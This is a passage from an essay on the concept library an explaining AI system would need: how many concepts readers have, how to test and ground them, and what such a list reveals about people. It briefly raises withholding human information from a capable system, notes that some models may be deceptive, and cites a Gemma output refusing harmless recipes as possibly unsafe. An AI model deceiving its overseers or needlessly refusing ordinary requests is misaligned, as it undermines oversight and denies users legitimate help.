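Real vocabularies don't match words to concepts one to one, because some words have several meanings and some meanings have several words. The learner in this calculation also has exactly the concepts that English names, which is unlikely for a child and even less likely for a machine. If the learner instead had 400,000 concepts, ten for every word, the pairing would take about 741,000 bits, only a third more. The saving depends on the learner already having the right concepts, so the lower bound would apply to a system that had formed the same concepts as its readers. Even for that system, the library would take well over 100,000 times as much information as the four bits that specify a memory limit.

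### What a count of words leaves out

A vocabulary test misses concepts that have no name, and there may be many of them. A chess master, for example, is usually credited with knowing tens of thousands of patterns, very few of which have names in a dictionary. People also recognise many kinds of face, gait and building that they could not label. They have skills that a short phrase hardly captures, such as seeing when to complete the square in algebra. All of this knowledge can make an explanation easier to follow.

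In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people hold in long-term memory. Mollica and Piantadosi report that he used several methods and got around a billion bits each time, which is 80 times their own estimate for language. Much of that memory presumably concerns particular places and events, which a concept library wouldn't need, but that still leaves ample room for concepts without words.

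Names are missing too. Brysbaert and colleagues guess that a person knows thousands or tens of thousands of names. When they tested Dutch speakers on 15,000 fiction authors, few people knew more than 500. A library for mathematicians would need some names, since "Hilbert space" and "Galois group" are ordinary mathematical terms.

A reader can know a word without knowing all its senses. In version 3.0 of WordNet, 26,896 of the 155,287 entries have more than one sense, and these average about three, according to openSUSE's manual page *wnstats*. Nearly every adult would say yes to "ring", "field" and "normal" in a vocabulary test. But in algebra a ring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey certain laws, and most of those adults have never come across this sense. The library therefore has to list senses, because a list of words alone would let a system use all three terms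 in their technical senses without explaining them.

### Lists compiled by hand

Several groups have spent decades writing down concepts one by one, and their lists are much longer than anyone's vocabulary:

| Inventory | Subject | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Open English Wordnet | General English | 120,564 |
| SNOMED CT | Clinical medicine | More than 360,000 |
| Cyc (2012) | Common sense and general knowledge | About 500,000 |
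| UMLS Metathesaurus (2026) | Biomedicine | About 3.53 million |

Open English Wordnet, a free database like WordNet, counts each set of synonyms with a shared definition as one unit. SNOMED CT is a terminology for health records used in more than eighty countries, and its figure comes from SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*. The largest inventory, the UMLS, merges 195 biomedical vocabularies, including SNOMED CT. It contains 18.06 million names, or about five per concept, according to the US National Library of Medicine's notice *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

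Cyc aims for the widest scope of the four. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes its approach as educating a machine with curated pieces of explicit knowledge and rules of thumb, from which a program called an inference engine draws logical conclusions. LessWrong gives Cyc's size in 2012 as around 500,000 concepts and 5,000,000 assertions, or about ten assertions per concept.

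The assertions matter because a concept is of little use without its links to others. A reader who has the concept of a bridge also knows that bridges carry loads and can collapse, so an explanation can rely on those facts without stating them. In the US edition of SNOMED CT, NLM counts approximately 903,000 links among more than 300,000 concepts. Picking out one of 300,000 concepts takes about 18 bits, so naming both ends of every link takes about 33 million bits, not counting the bits needed to say what kind of link each one is. A more efficient encoding would need fewer, but by this rough calculation the links in a single medical terminology take more than twice as many bits as Mollica and Piantadosi's total estimate for English.

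No reader's library matches any of these inventories, because the compilers set out to cover a subject. Brysbaert and colleagues' median 20-year-old has learned 1.7 base words a day since the age of two. At that rate, learning 360,000 clinical concepts would take 580 years. MathLib's 463,719 elements likewise far exceed what one mathematician could remember. A designer would still have to find out which entries a particular reader knows.

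### How far a narrower subject helps

Limiting the system to one subject may not make the library small. SNOMED CT covers only medicine, yet its concepts outnumber the words the median 20-year-old knows by more than eight to one. However, this is again a catalogue of the subject, and a specialist may know far fewer concepts than it lists.

No comparable survey seems to exist for mathematicians or engineers, but the rate of 1.7 a day allows a guess. A mathematician who learned technical concepts at that rate through ten years of study and research would know about 6,000, plus the 2,000 common words that learners' dictionaries try to use in their definitions. An engineer might know as many technical concepts, plus 2,000 from three years of mathematics. Because engineers make things for people to use, their library would also need perhaps 5,000 everyday words for objects and activities, on top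 of the common 2,000. For a lay reader who may ask about anything, the library would need the 42,000 lemmas and 4,200 expressions from the vocabulary studies.

| Reader | General words | Technical concepts | Total | Bits, at 300 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician, on mathematics | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 2.4 million |
| Engineer, on engineering | 7,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 4.5 million |
| Lay reader, on any subject | 46,000 | none | 46,000 | 14 million |

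These totals are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They count only concepts with names, and a mathematician's stock of unnamed tricks may be as large as a chess master's stock of patterns. If the estimates are roughly right, restricting the subject shortens the library by a factor of three to six, but a mathematician's library would still take 600,000 times as much information to specify as a memory limit.

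The lay reader's list is the longest only because it covers every subject. For mathematics alone, the list might include just the 2,000 common words and a few hundred ideas from school. Explanations would have to be longer with such a small library.

### Choosing a population

Mathematicians differ in what they know, although the table uses "a mathematician" to stand for all of them. A number theorist and a statistician may share little technical knowledge beyond their first degrees, so a library meant for both would leave out most of the 6,000 technical concepts. General vocabulary varies too. Among 20-year-olds, someone at the boundary of the top 5 per cent knows nearly twice as many words as someone at the boundary of the bottom 5 per cent. Brysbaert and colleagues also found a substantial difference between levels of education, most of which seems to develop during the years of study.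 They suspect that their own list is most likely to be missing recent words and words common only in some regions.

Two people with equally large vocabularies can also know different words. If each knows 42,000 of the 61,800 lemmas, they must share at least 22,200. They surely share many more, since almost everyone knows the common words, but we still can't tell from a median of 42,000 which words belong in the library. If a system already had every word and meaning on the list, recording which words one person knows would take at most another 61,800 bits, one for each word, and the record would describe only that person.

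To write one list for many people, the designer has to name a population *P* and a share *q*, and then define the library as

*L*(*P*, *q*) = the concepts that at least a share *q* of *P* has.

A higher *q* gives a shorter list that suits more people. If *P* is everyone with a mathematics degree, unique factorisation would probably stay on the list at a *q* of 95 per cent, while most research-level concepts would not. No source defines the library this way, but "known" needs some such definition to have a meaning for more than one reader.

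The share of readers who know each concept has to be higher than it might seem, because an answer usually draws on many concepts. If an answer uses 20 concepts, each known to 95 per cent of readers, and knowing one does not affect the chance of knowing another, only about 36 per cent of readers would know all 20. In practice the same readers tend to be missing several concepts, so the true figure would be higher, though never above 95 per cent. To guarantee that at least 90 per cent of readers know all 20, regardless of how much the gaps in their knowledge overlap, each concept would have to be known to at least 99.5 per cent.

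## How to find out which concepts a reader has

A vocabulary survey can count the words people claim to know, but a designer filling a library has to decide whether enough readers have each concept. Teachers face much the same problem with every new class, and developers of teaching software have worked on it since the 1970s.

### Testing what a student knows

An early approach was the overlay model, which represents a student's knowledge as a subset of an expert's. The programmer lists the expert's concepts and notes which ones each exercise uses. As the student works, the program ticks off the concepts that the answers demonstrate. If the list has 6,000 technical concepts, the rough guess for a mathematician, the overlay stores 6,000 bits about each student. A domain-restricted system could write the list from its own knowledge of the subject, so only the ticks would describe people. But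 an overlay can't represent concepts that the student has and the expert lacks, or mistaken versions of a concept. If a student believes that multiplying always makes a number larger, the overlay shows only that multiplication is unticked.

Most patterns of ticks never occur, because people learn some concepts before others. In 1985 Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne turned this observation into a mathematical theory, the theory of knowledge spaces. Take four concepts related to the proofs that no fraction squares to 2:

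- *D*, divisibility of whole numbers
- *P*, prime numbers
- *F*, fractions in lowest terms
- *U*, unique factorisation

Four concepts allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Suppose that everyone learns *D* before *P* and *F*, and *P* before *U*. Then only seven patterns remain, which the theory calls knowledge states:

∅, {*D*}, {*D*, *P*}, {*D*, *F*}, {*D*, *P*, *F*}, {*D*, *P*, *U*}, {*D*, *P*, *F*, *U*}

Identifying one of the seven states takes about 2.8 bits instead of 4, and the test is shorter. A program could ask about primes first. If the reader knows them, four states remain, and questions about *F* and *U* identify the right one. If not, three states remain, and questions about *D* and *F* are enough. A collection of states is a knowledge space if it includes knowing nothing and knowing everything, and if combining any two states gives a state in the collection. So when two students pool what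 they know, the result is also a possible state.

The saving can be much larger in a bigger subject. A thousand unrelated concepts take 1,000 bits per reader. If they fall into ten chains of a hundred, and people learn each chain strictly in order, about 67 bits are enough. This requires knowing the order, which teachers can supply from experience or researchers can infer from many students' answers. It can't always be read off mathematical definitions, because people often learn in a different order. For example, a formal library constructs the real numbers before it proves anything about π, but schoolchildren use π for years, and most never see the construction. The prerequisites that shorten the test therefore depend partly on how people are taught.

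In their simplest form, these models treat a correct answer as proof of knowledge, although students guess and make careless slips. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, instead keeps a probability *p* that the student has a given skill. It uses three more numbers: the chance *g* of guessing correctly without the skill, the chance *s* of slipping despite having it, and the chance *t* of learning it during one exercise. After a correct answer, the program replaces *p* with

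*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*],

and after a wrong one with

*p*′ = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)].

It then allows for learning, so the probability before the next exercise is *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, with *g* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.1. One correct answer raises it to 0.84 and a second to 0.96, but a wrong first answer lowers it to 0.20.

The standard version assumes that students never forget, which is reasonable within a school term but doubtful for an engineer who last used a theorem ten years ago. It also requires a history of each person's answers, which is far more data than a library needs. A designer could test a sample of readers, list the concepts that at least a share *q* of them have, and give the system only that list, while the testers keep the detailed records.

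### Concepts that people define by example

Testing works when the tester already knows what each concept is. If a concept is new to a system, the system needs both the concept's name and a way to recognise it in its own data. Researchers call this link between a name and the data a grounding, and they usually build it from examples.

Two earlier methods for explaining image classifiers show how this works. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. A person supplies pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by the activity they cause in one layer of a neural network, and this gives a direction in that layer that represents stripes. Researchers can then measure whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". In a concept bottleneck model,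 which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network first predicts a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. If it gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the answer changes. In both methods people provide the names and labelled examples, so the result reflects what those people count as striped.

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that a system's grounding of a concept should approximate how its users understand it. For everyday concepts, they think labels from workers recruited online are generally good enough, since most people agree on ordinary words, with some cultural variation. Specialised fields may need their own data, and the paper suggests spreading the cost through concept databases that many systems can share. They see little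 reason to expect that concepts a system forms for its own efficiency will match people's. If they are right, a designer needs examples labelled by people and cannot rely on the system's own categories.

Labelling is slow when a concept is rare. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) reduces the work by using the system's existing causal knowledge. In its test case, a simple version of Minecraft, an agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system lacks that concept. The user tells the system that being in the storage area comes before having the broken ladder. The system then finds moments just before the agent picks up the broken ladder, asks the user to label them and similar states, and trains a classifier on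 the answers. It uses the classifier to steer the agent and keeps the concept for later users.

This means each concept takes less effort per user as more people use it, but sharing the vocabulary means assuming that any user would understand every concept in it. If the next user thinks of the doorway as part of the storage area and the first did not, the system will apply the first user's boundary to both. Each concept was added because somebody wanted the agent to avoid something, so the list records what users dislike as well as how they divide up the world.

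### Noticing that a concept is missing

Any list that people write from memory will have gaps. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) designed a system that can detect some of these gaps. They used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. The system plans with a simulator whose inner workings the player doesn't understand, but it has to explain its plan using concepts the player has listed and illustrated with examples.

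Suppose the player asks why the character doesn't walk left. The move fails in the simulator, so the system looks for a condition for walking left that the failing state doesn't meet. It starts with every listed concept that is absent from that state, such as "holding the key", "on the top platform" and "no skull on the left". Then it samples nearby states in which walking left works. If a concept is also absent from one of those states, it can't be necessary, and the system rules it out. A successful step left without the key rules out the first concept, and a successful step on a lower platform rules out the second. "No skull on the left" remains as the explanation. If the player had listed nothing about the skull, no concepts would remain, and the system would report that the vocabulary was incomplete.

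The system uses a similar search for alternatives that work but cost too much. For example, in a modified version of the game, the character can attack the skull. The system can answer that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while its whole plan costs 20. It looks for an explanation that uses few concepts, and if no combination of concepts on the list accounts for the extra cost, it again reports a gap.

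The method can also miss a gap if it takes too few samples, because an irrelevant concept may survive by coincidence and pass for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate how confident the system should be in an explanation and have it withhold weak ones. If the classifiers make mistakes, the system can't rule out a concept from a single state and has to lower that concept's probability gradually. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that when the system interprets people rather than explaining itself, someone demonstrating a task may have an unlisted concept in mind, and the system may choose a listed one that happens to fit. They suggest that the system always treat its interpretation as somewhat uncertain.

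The length test reveals missing concepts less clearly, because some proofs are too long under any library. None of these checks detects the opposite error, where the library lists a concept the reader doesn't have.

Once the system has found a gap, the remedy depends on whether the person has the missing concept. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest a way to recover concepts that the person merely forgot to list. The system shows the person one state in which the action fails and another in which it succeeds, then prompts them to name a concept present only in the second. To check the answer, it shows more states in which the action succeeds. If the concept is absent from any of them, it prompts the person for another. If the person has never had the concept, the system has to teach it and find an intuitive name for it. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general method for doing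 this.

### Asking a language model for the list

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write a concept list in minutes without anyone running a survey or labelling anything. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) reports an experiment using such a list with a concept bottleneck model that classifies pictures, including pictures of birds. To look for concepts missing from an initial set, the researchers asked a language model for the ten most important features of each class, which gave 2,000 concepts. They also searched an existing concept set. For the yellow-breasted chat, the first few concepts the method added included "tree" from the existing set and "melodious song" from the new one.

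The researchers suggest that the method was using more varied concepts to make up for inaccurate visual ones, and that this might prompt experts to make discoveries. The result is less encouraging for a library of known concepts. Every reader understands "melodious song", but a photograph contains no sound, so the classifier was matching the phrase to something else in the picture. The name came from what people write about the bird, and nothing in the picture could be used to correct it.

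Designers who use a language model don't need to collect new data about people, because the language model has already learned a great deal about them from text that people wrote. The method still relies on a model of people, which is now part of the language model, and the designer passes an extract of it to the domain-restricted system. That may be worthwhile even so, because a language model has learned too much for anyone to read, but a person can read the extract and delete entries before the system receives it.

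The prompt also matters. Asking a language model "What are the most important features of this bird?" produces a list of features, but the designer needs to know which of them readers understand. The model can answer that too, but its answer is a guess about people, so the designer should check it. One way is to draw 300 entries at random from the list and test each on enough readers. If all 300 pass, the designer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the entries on the whole list would fail. (This is standard sampling arithmetic, not a procedure from the literature.) This check can't find concepts that are missing from the list.

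### Teaching the reader instead

All these methods take the reader's concepts as given. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people will have to learn new ones, because machines form concepts we have no words for. They accept that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but point out that without the word "house" we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't make compounds such as "houseboat". A useful new word also has to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to come up often. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific.

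Whether a new word is worth teaching depends on how often it comes up. Suppose a concept takes 50 words to describe and 500 to teach properly. Each use of the new word then saves 49 words, so by the eleventh use the total saved exceeds the length of the lesson. For a single short answer, describing the concept would be better.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried a way to make such words. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. They added a new word and adjusted only its embedding until requests containing the word produced the desired kind of answer. Some of their words carry a human concept to the machine, such as a word that makes it keep to a length limit. One was meant to carry a machine concept to humans. They had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, mostly out of five, and trained a word for what Gemma rates as good. When requests asked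 for "extremely" good answers in this sense, the answers averaged 3.8 by Gemma's scoring, compared with 3.2 when requests asked for "extremely not" good ones. The first kind of request produced a tiramisu recipe in effusive language, and the second produced a refusal to give recipes that might be unsafe.

A person still has to work out the word's meaning from such examples. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model could explain it. The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked a small version of Gemma a set of questions about each word. A second model condensed the replies into a description, which the researchers used in place of the word. On average, the trained words moved Gemma's answers 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to that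 of the training examples, and the descriptions moved them 83 per cent.

This test measures whether a description works on Gemma, not whether it teaches a person what the word means. For example, the description of the word for wrong answers asked for incomplete sentences, random words or strings of characters. It scored 127 per cent, more than the word itself, presumably because gibberish is about as wrong as an answer can be. But the training examples had shown incorrect answers, so someone who learned the word from this description would mistakenly expect gibberish.

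In *Position*, Ayonrinde (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks has concentrated on whether explanations are faithful to the network, and should pay more attention to whether they are understandable and well communicated. Ayonrinde analyses two ways to use a network's own representations to teach people new concepts, called Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. Judging by its name, the first might have a reader complete a lesson before seeing the explanation that depends on it.

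Even a system that can teach new concepts needs the library, because each lesson has to use concepts the reader already has. In the four-concept example, a reader who knows only divisibility is ready to learn about primes or lowest terms, but a lesson on unique factorisation would have to teach primes first. In the dictionary studies, too, a learner who could look up every other word still needed to know a few hundred to begin with. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim likewise say that a new word has to name something the learner is able to grasp. They note that the researchers who taught machine concepts to chess grandmasters chose champions, who were more likely to know enough to learn them.

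Teaching therefore replaces the full list with a shorter list of prerequisites, but the system also has to find out where each reader should start. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to do this in conversation, by building a model of what the user knows and misunderstands. They argue that without information about the user, an explainer has to rely on luck or say far too much. Teaching this way would require a more detailed model of the user than any list provides. Kim and colleagues think their approach is less suitable for high-stakes uses of models that may be deceptive.

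A textbook author can teach without a model of each reader by stating the prerequisites and writing the same course for everyone. The designer of a domain-restricted system could likewise write a fixed course, have people test the readers, and let only those who pass use the system's answers. The library would consist of the syllabus and its prerequisites, and the system would never see an individual's results. No source proposes this arrangement. Its drawback is that the course takes time and excludes everyone who hasn't taken it, so it would suit a team of engineers who work with one system for years much better than a member of the public with one question.

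### Having a word and being able to reason with it

Whatever the source of the list, an entry can mean that the reader only recognises the word, applies it to the same things as other people do, or can reason with the concept. A reader can recognise a word and still use it very differently from other people, as an accident in the second neologism study showed. The researchers had trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, it suggested "lack" among others. When they added a request for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

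"Lack" would be on any list of words that English speakers know, but hardly any of them would take "a lack answer" to mean a short one. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. If a system used them in its explanations, readers would misunderstand even though every word was in the library. Labelled examples offer some protection, because they show how people apply a word. A designer could keep a few hundred of them from the system and check whether it labels them as readers do.

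Agreeing on examples doesn't prove that a reader understands a concept. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A person could use their word for Gemma's concept of a good answer every day, and get the answers it produces, without being able to say what those answers have in common. Readers are also unreliable judges of their own understanding. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, warn that an explanation can make people feel they understand something when they don't. They also cite evidence that people can learn more by producing explanations than by receiving them, which suggests asking readers to explain a step themselves instead of asking whether they followed it.

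Three readers can all say they know the term "unique factorisation" but understand it to different degrees. One has only heard it in a lecture. Another can break 60 into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 and knows that no other primes will do. A third also sees why 2 must occur an even number of times in the factorisation of any square. The three-line proof that no fraction squares to 2 is enough for only the third reader. The second needs an extra line explaining that squaring a number doubles the count of each of its primes, and the first needs a lesson on unique factorisation. If a library were compiled by asking people whether they know the term, all three would get the same proof.

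## What the library reveals about people

Once testers have compiled a library, the designer has to decide whether to give it to the system. Every entry is a fact about people, and a capable system might also infer from the entries things nobody meant to tell it, such as what readers' bodies are like or how their families live.

### An upper limit

Information theory limits how much the system can work out from the library *L*. Let *H* be the facts about people that the designer would like to withhold. The entropy of *L*, written *S*(*L*) here, is the number of bits the system needs, on average, to learn which library its readers have. The mutual information *I*(*L*; *H*) is the average number of bits by which seeing *L* reduces the system's uncertainty about *H*. Then

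*I*(*L*; *H*) = *S*(*L*) − *S*(*L* | *H*) ≤ *S*(*L*),

where *S*(*L* | *H*) is the uncertainty about the library that would remain for someone who knew *H*. That can't be negative, so a list can't reveal more about people than its own entropy. Clever reasoning doesn't raise the limit, because any conclusion computed from *L* alone carries at most *I*(*L*; *H*) bits about *H*. The limit is only four bits for a memory limit between 1 and 16, but it runs to millions of bits for a lay reader's library, so it rules out very little.

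It also applies only to what the system infers from the list alone. Let *W* be what the system already knows about the world. The system can infer more from the library when it also uses *W*, just as an eavesdropper can read an encrypted message only with the key.

Suppose a library names ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, and the system thinks its readers are equally likely to have 8, 10 or 12 fingers, counting thumbs. That is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the system has no idea how counting relates to bodies, the names don't reduce this uncertainty. But suppose it knows enough biology to expect that a species counts in a base equal to its number of fingers 80 per cent of the time, and in each of the other two bases 10 per cent of the time. (The probabilities here are made up.) Seeing base ten then raises the probability of ten fingers from a third to 80 per cent. That leaves 0.92 bits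 of uncertainty, so the list has revealed 0.66 bits about readers' hands. The inference could still be wrong, since speakers of Yuki, a language of California, counted in eights by using the gaps between their fingers.

With the background knowledge included, the formula becomes

*I*(*L*; *H* | *W*) = *S*(*L* | *W*) − *S*(*L* | *H*, *W*) ≤ *S*(*L* | *W*).

Background knowledge can therefore increase what the list reveals, as with the fingers, but it also lowers the limit, because entries the system could have predicted add no information.

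A few bits can still matter a great deal. Suppose the system knows the anatomy and habits of 500 primate species, and a few library entries reveal which species its readers belong to. It has learned at most nine bits from the library, but it can now apply everything it knows about that species to its readers. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with the mutual information between human preferences and everything a system knows. By that standard, the biology in this example reveals far more than the library does.

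### Codes, links, definitions and names

How much a library reveals depends on which parts of it the system receives:

| Part of the library | What it could reveal about readers |
|---|---|
| Bare code numbers | How many concepts they have |
| Links between concepts | Which ideas they connect, and perhaps which subject the library covers |
| Definitions or labelled examples | What they deal with, and what they use it for |
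| Names | Which things they find alike, and where their words came from |
| Share of readers who know each entry | How common each piece of knowledge is |

A list of 46,000 code numbers reveals little beyond its length, which takes about 16 bits to state. But a system can't use the codes to write an explanation without their meanings.

Links reveal more, even without names. In 2009 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov removed the names from a map of who followed whom on Twitter and compared its links with those on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They identified about a third of the people with accounts on both, with an error rate of 12 per cent. A system with its own map of mathematics might identify the anonymous entries in a mathematical library the same way.

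The links can also differ between groups who know the same words. *Understanding Love in the L1 and the Additional Language* compares the words two groups of language learners connected with love. In the additional language, the group who spoke Spanish and Arabic mentioned "God" and "paradise", but the group who spoke only Spanish did not. The researchers suggest culture might explain the difference, though the groups had also used the language in different settings.

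Definitions probably reveal the most about people, because they often describe what things are for. A definition of "handrail" is likely to mention hands, stairs and falling.

Names add information about which things people find alike. *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026), a press release from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, describes a study of 1,995 languages from 193 families, which found that people tend to create a new word when reusing an old one would cause confusion. A shared name for the wings of birds and planes therefore suggests that people see a likeness between them and seldom mix them up. The form of a name can also point to its origin. In the dialect dictionary that *Linking Linguistic and Geographic Distance in Four Semantic Domains* analyses, words about the church are highly standardised and often come from Latin, while words about clothing are much less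 uniform. A designer could withhold this information from the system by having it write in codes, which a separate program would turn into words for the reader.

Records of who knows or uses each word can reveal patterns that the shared vocabulary hides. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) examines colour words among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The Hadza had no name for many of the coloured tiles and seldom agreed on names for the rest. But comparing how individuals used their words revealed early forms of the colour categories common in other languages. Averages for each word would not have shown this, so a designer who gives the system only a finished list leaves out a good deal of information about people.

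### What colour words reveal

Researchers already infer facts about people from vocabularies, and colour words are one of the most developed examples. In the World Color Survey, they showed speakers of 110 languages a chart of 330 colours and asked them to name each one. Unrelated languages often divide the chart in similar ways. Vagla and Martu-Wangka, for example, each have six basic colour terms with very similar boundaries, although their speakers live nearly 14,000 kilometres apart.

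One explanation treats a vocabulary as a code. Each added distinction helps the listener identify the colour but makes the code more complex. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) recounts a 2018 finding that human colour vocabularies come close to the best possible compromise between simplicity and precision. The best compromise depends on how similar colours look to people and how often people need to mention each one. If a vocabulary is efficient, researchers who know how its speakers perceive colour can work backwards to what those speakers need to talk about.

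Perception and need are hard to separate. *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (Gibson, Futrell and colleagues, 2017) found that speakers communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones, and attributed this to need. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tested whether perception alone could produce the same pattern. For each language, the researchers made an artificial vocabulary by grouping colours that look alike, without using any information about need. These vocabularies also favoured warm colours, so the original finding did not show that need was responsible.

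They then calculated which pattern of need would make each vocabulary most informative. The pattern inferred from real languages differed from the one inferred from the artificial vocabularies, with light and dark as the two most needed colours. They concluded that need shapes colour words, but not for the reason Gibson and colleagues gave.

Earlier models, such as the one in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), assumed that the need to mention a given colour is the same in every language. *What we talk about when we talk about colors* (Twomey, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) estimated these needs separately for 130 languages, using the colour that speakers chose as the best example of each term. On average, the need to mention bright yellows and reds was up to 36 times as great as for some browns and pale blue-greens. The colours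 people most needed to mention matched those of salient objects, including ripe fruits that primates eat. Differences between languages partly followed geography and local plants and animals.

A table of colour terms can provide evidence about diet and habitat, but only when combined with other information. Twomey and colleagues needed a model of human colour vision, data on the colours of objects, and the assumption that vocabularies are efficient. They also needed to know where each term lies on the colour chart, which a bare list of terms doesn't include.

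A dispute about the colour blue shows how uncertain such inferences can be. Many languages have one word for green and blue. In 2021 Josserand and colleagues proposed that strong sunlight contributes to this by yellowing the lens of the eye, which weakens the perception of blue. Hardy and colleagues replied that older Americans name colours as younger ones do, despite their aged lenses, and that cultural needs are a simpler explanation. In *Reply to*, Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that people in very sunny regions receive far more ultraviolet light, and that strong filters imitating aged lenses did change how people named blue. They agreed that the matter is unsettled. So a missing word for blue could be evidence about eyes, technology or surroundings.

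### Words for relatives

Words for relatives can be analysed in a similar way. If English speakers mention elder and younger brothers equally often, the word "brother" leaves the listener one bit short of knowing which is meant. Separate words supply that bit but enlarge the vocabulary. Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, found that the world's kinship vocabularies come close to the best compromise between simplicity and informativeness.

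Levinson (2012), in a commentary on their work, reports that the 56 relatives they studied could in theory be grouped in 10⁵⁵ ways, while the sample contained 487 actual kinship systems. Picking out one system takes about 183 bits if all 10⁵⁵ are possible, but fewer than nine if only those 487 are. A complete set of kinship terms could therefore add up to 183 bits to a knowledge of the logic of family trees alone, but at most nine to a knowledge of all the systems in the sample.

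Much of that difference may reflect efficient communication in general. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, had one neural network create names for relatives and another guess which relative each name referred to. The networks also came close to the best compromise, so an efficient kinship vocabulary isn't unique to human speakers.

The distinctions a language makes reveal more about its speakers. Vietnamese, for example, has different words for an aunt depending on which parent she is related to and whether she is older or younger than that parent. Levinson notes that the anthropologist George Murdock found strong correlations between types of kinship vocabulary and social organisation. But *Lexical diversity in kinship across languages and dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) found that kinship terms differ even among seven dialects of Arabic,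 so small differences in these words need not correspond to large differences in family life.

### Snow, rain and character

A system could also look at which subjects a language has many words for. *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow* (Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,574 dictionaries that translate between English and 616 other languages. For each subject, the researchers counted how often its English name appeared in each dictionary. The study confirmed 147 of 163 earlier claims about languages with many words for a particular subject, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *Linguistic relativity*. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut had the highest score for snow.

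These scores are a good guide to where it snows but a poor one to where it rains. The top languages for snow all come from snowy regions, but several of the top languages for rain come from southern Africa, where rainfall is only moderate. Kemp and colleagues suggest that people there talk about rain even when there is none because their survival depends on it. Other results, such as the prominence of agony in Hindi, have no agreed explanation.

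The people who compiled the dictionaries also influence the scores. Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a ‘Hoax’* points out that some of the dictionaries are centuries old and may reflect colonisers' interest in trade or Bible translation. The scores also depend on comparison between languages. A system with a single library would have nothing to compare it with, so it would have to judge from its own expectations whether twenty words for snow is a lot.

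Psychologists have studied the words for character within a single language since the nineteenth century. They start from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people create words for the personality differences that matter to them. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found 17,953 words in an unabridged dictionary that could describe a person's character or behaviour, of which about 4,500 named stable traits. Raymond Cattell reduced these to 35 groups in the 1940s. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five recurring factors in people's ratings of one another. These became the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

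The ratings showed which of the traits named in the dictionary go together. With only the list of words, a system could learn that people distinguish "punctual" from "tidy", but not that punctual people are often tidy. Text can partly replace the ratings. In 2022 Andrew Cutler and David Condon used language models to estimate how similar trait adjectives are. Their first three factors resembled those from ratings, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly. Even with ratings, psychologists disagree about the number of factors. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee argue for six, and a comparison led by Boele de Raad found only three that recur fully across languages.

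### Words inherited from a lost language

Linguists can learn about people who left no writing by comparing words from related languages. English "wheel", Greek *kyklos* and Sanskrit *cakra* differ in ways that match regular sound changes in many other words. They infer that all three come from a word in Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European and many Asian languages. Linguists have reconstructed words for axle, wool, honey and horse in the same way.

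David Anthony and Don Ringe argued in 2015 that these words help date the language. If its speakers had words for the parts of a wagon, most of its branches can't have separated before people had wagons, which archaeologists date to roughly 4000 to 3500 BC. Other researchers, who place the separation thousands of years earlier, reply that the branches may have formed their words for "wheel" independently, from an older verb meaning "turn", or borrowed them along with the invention.

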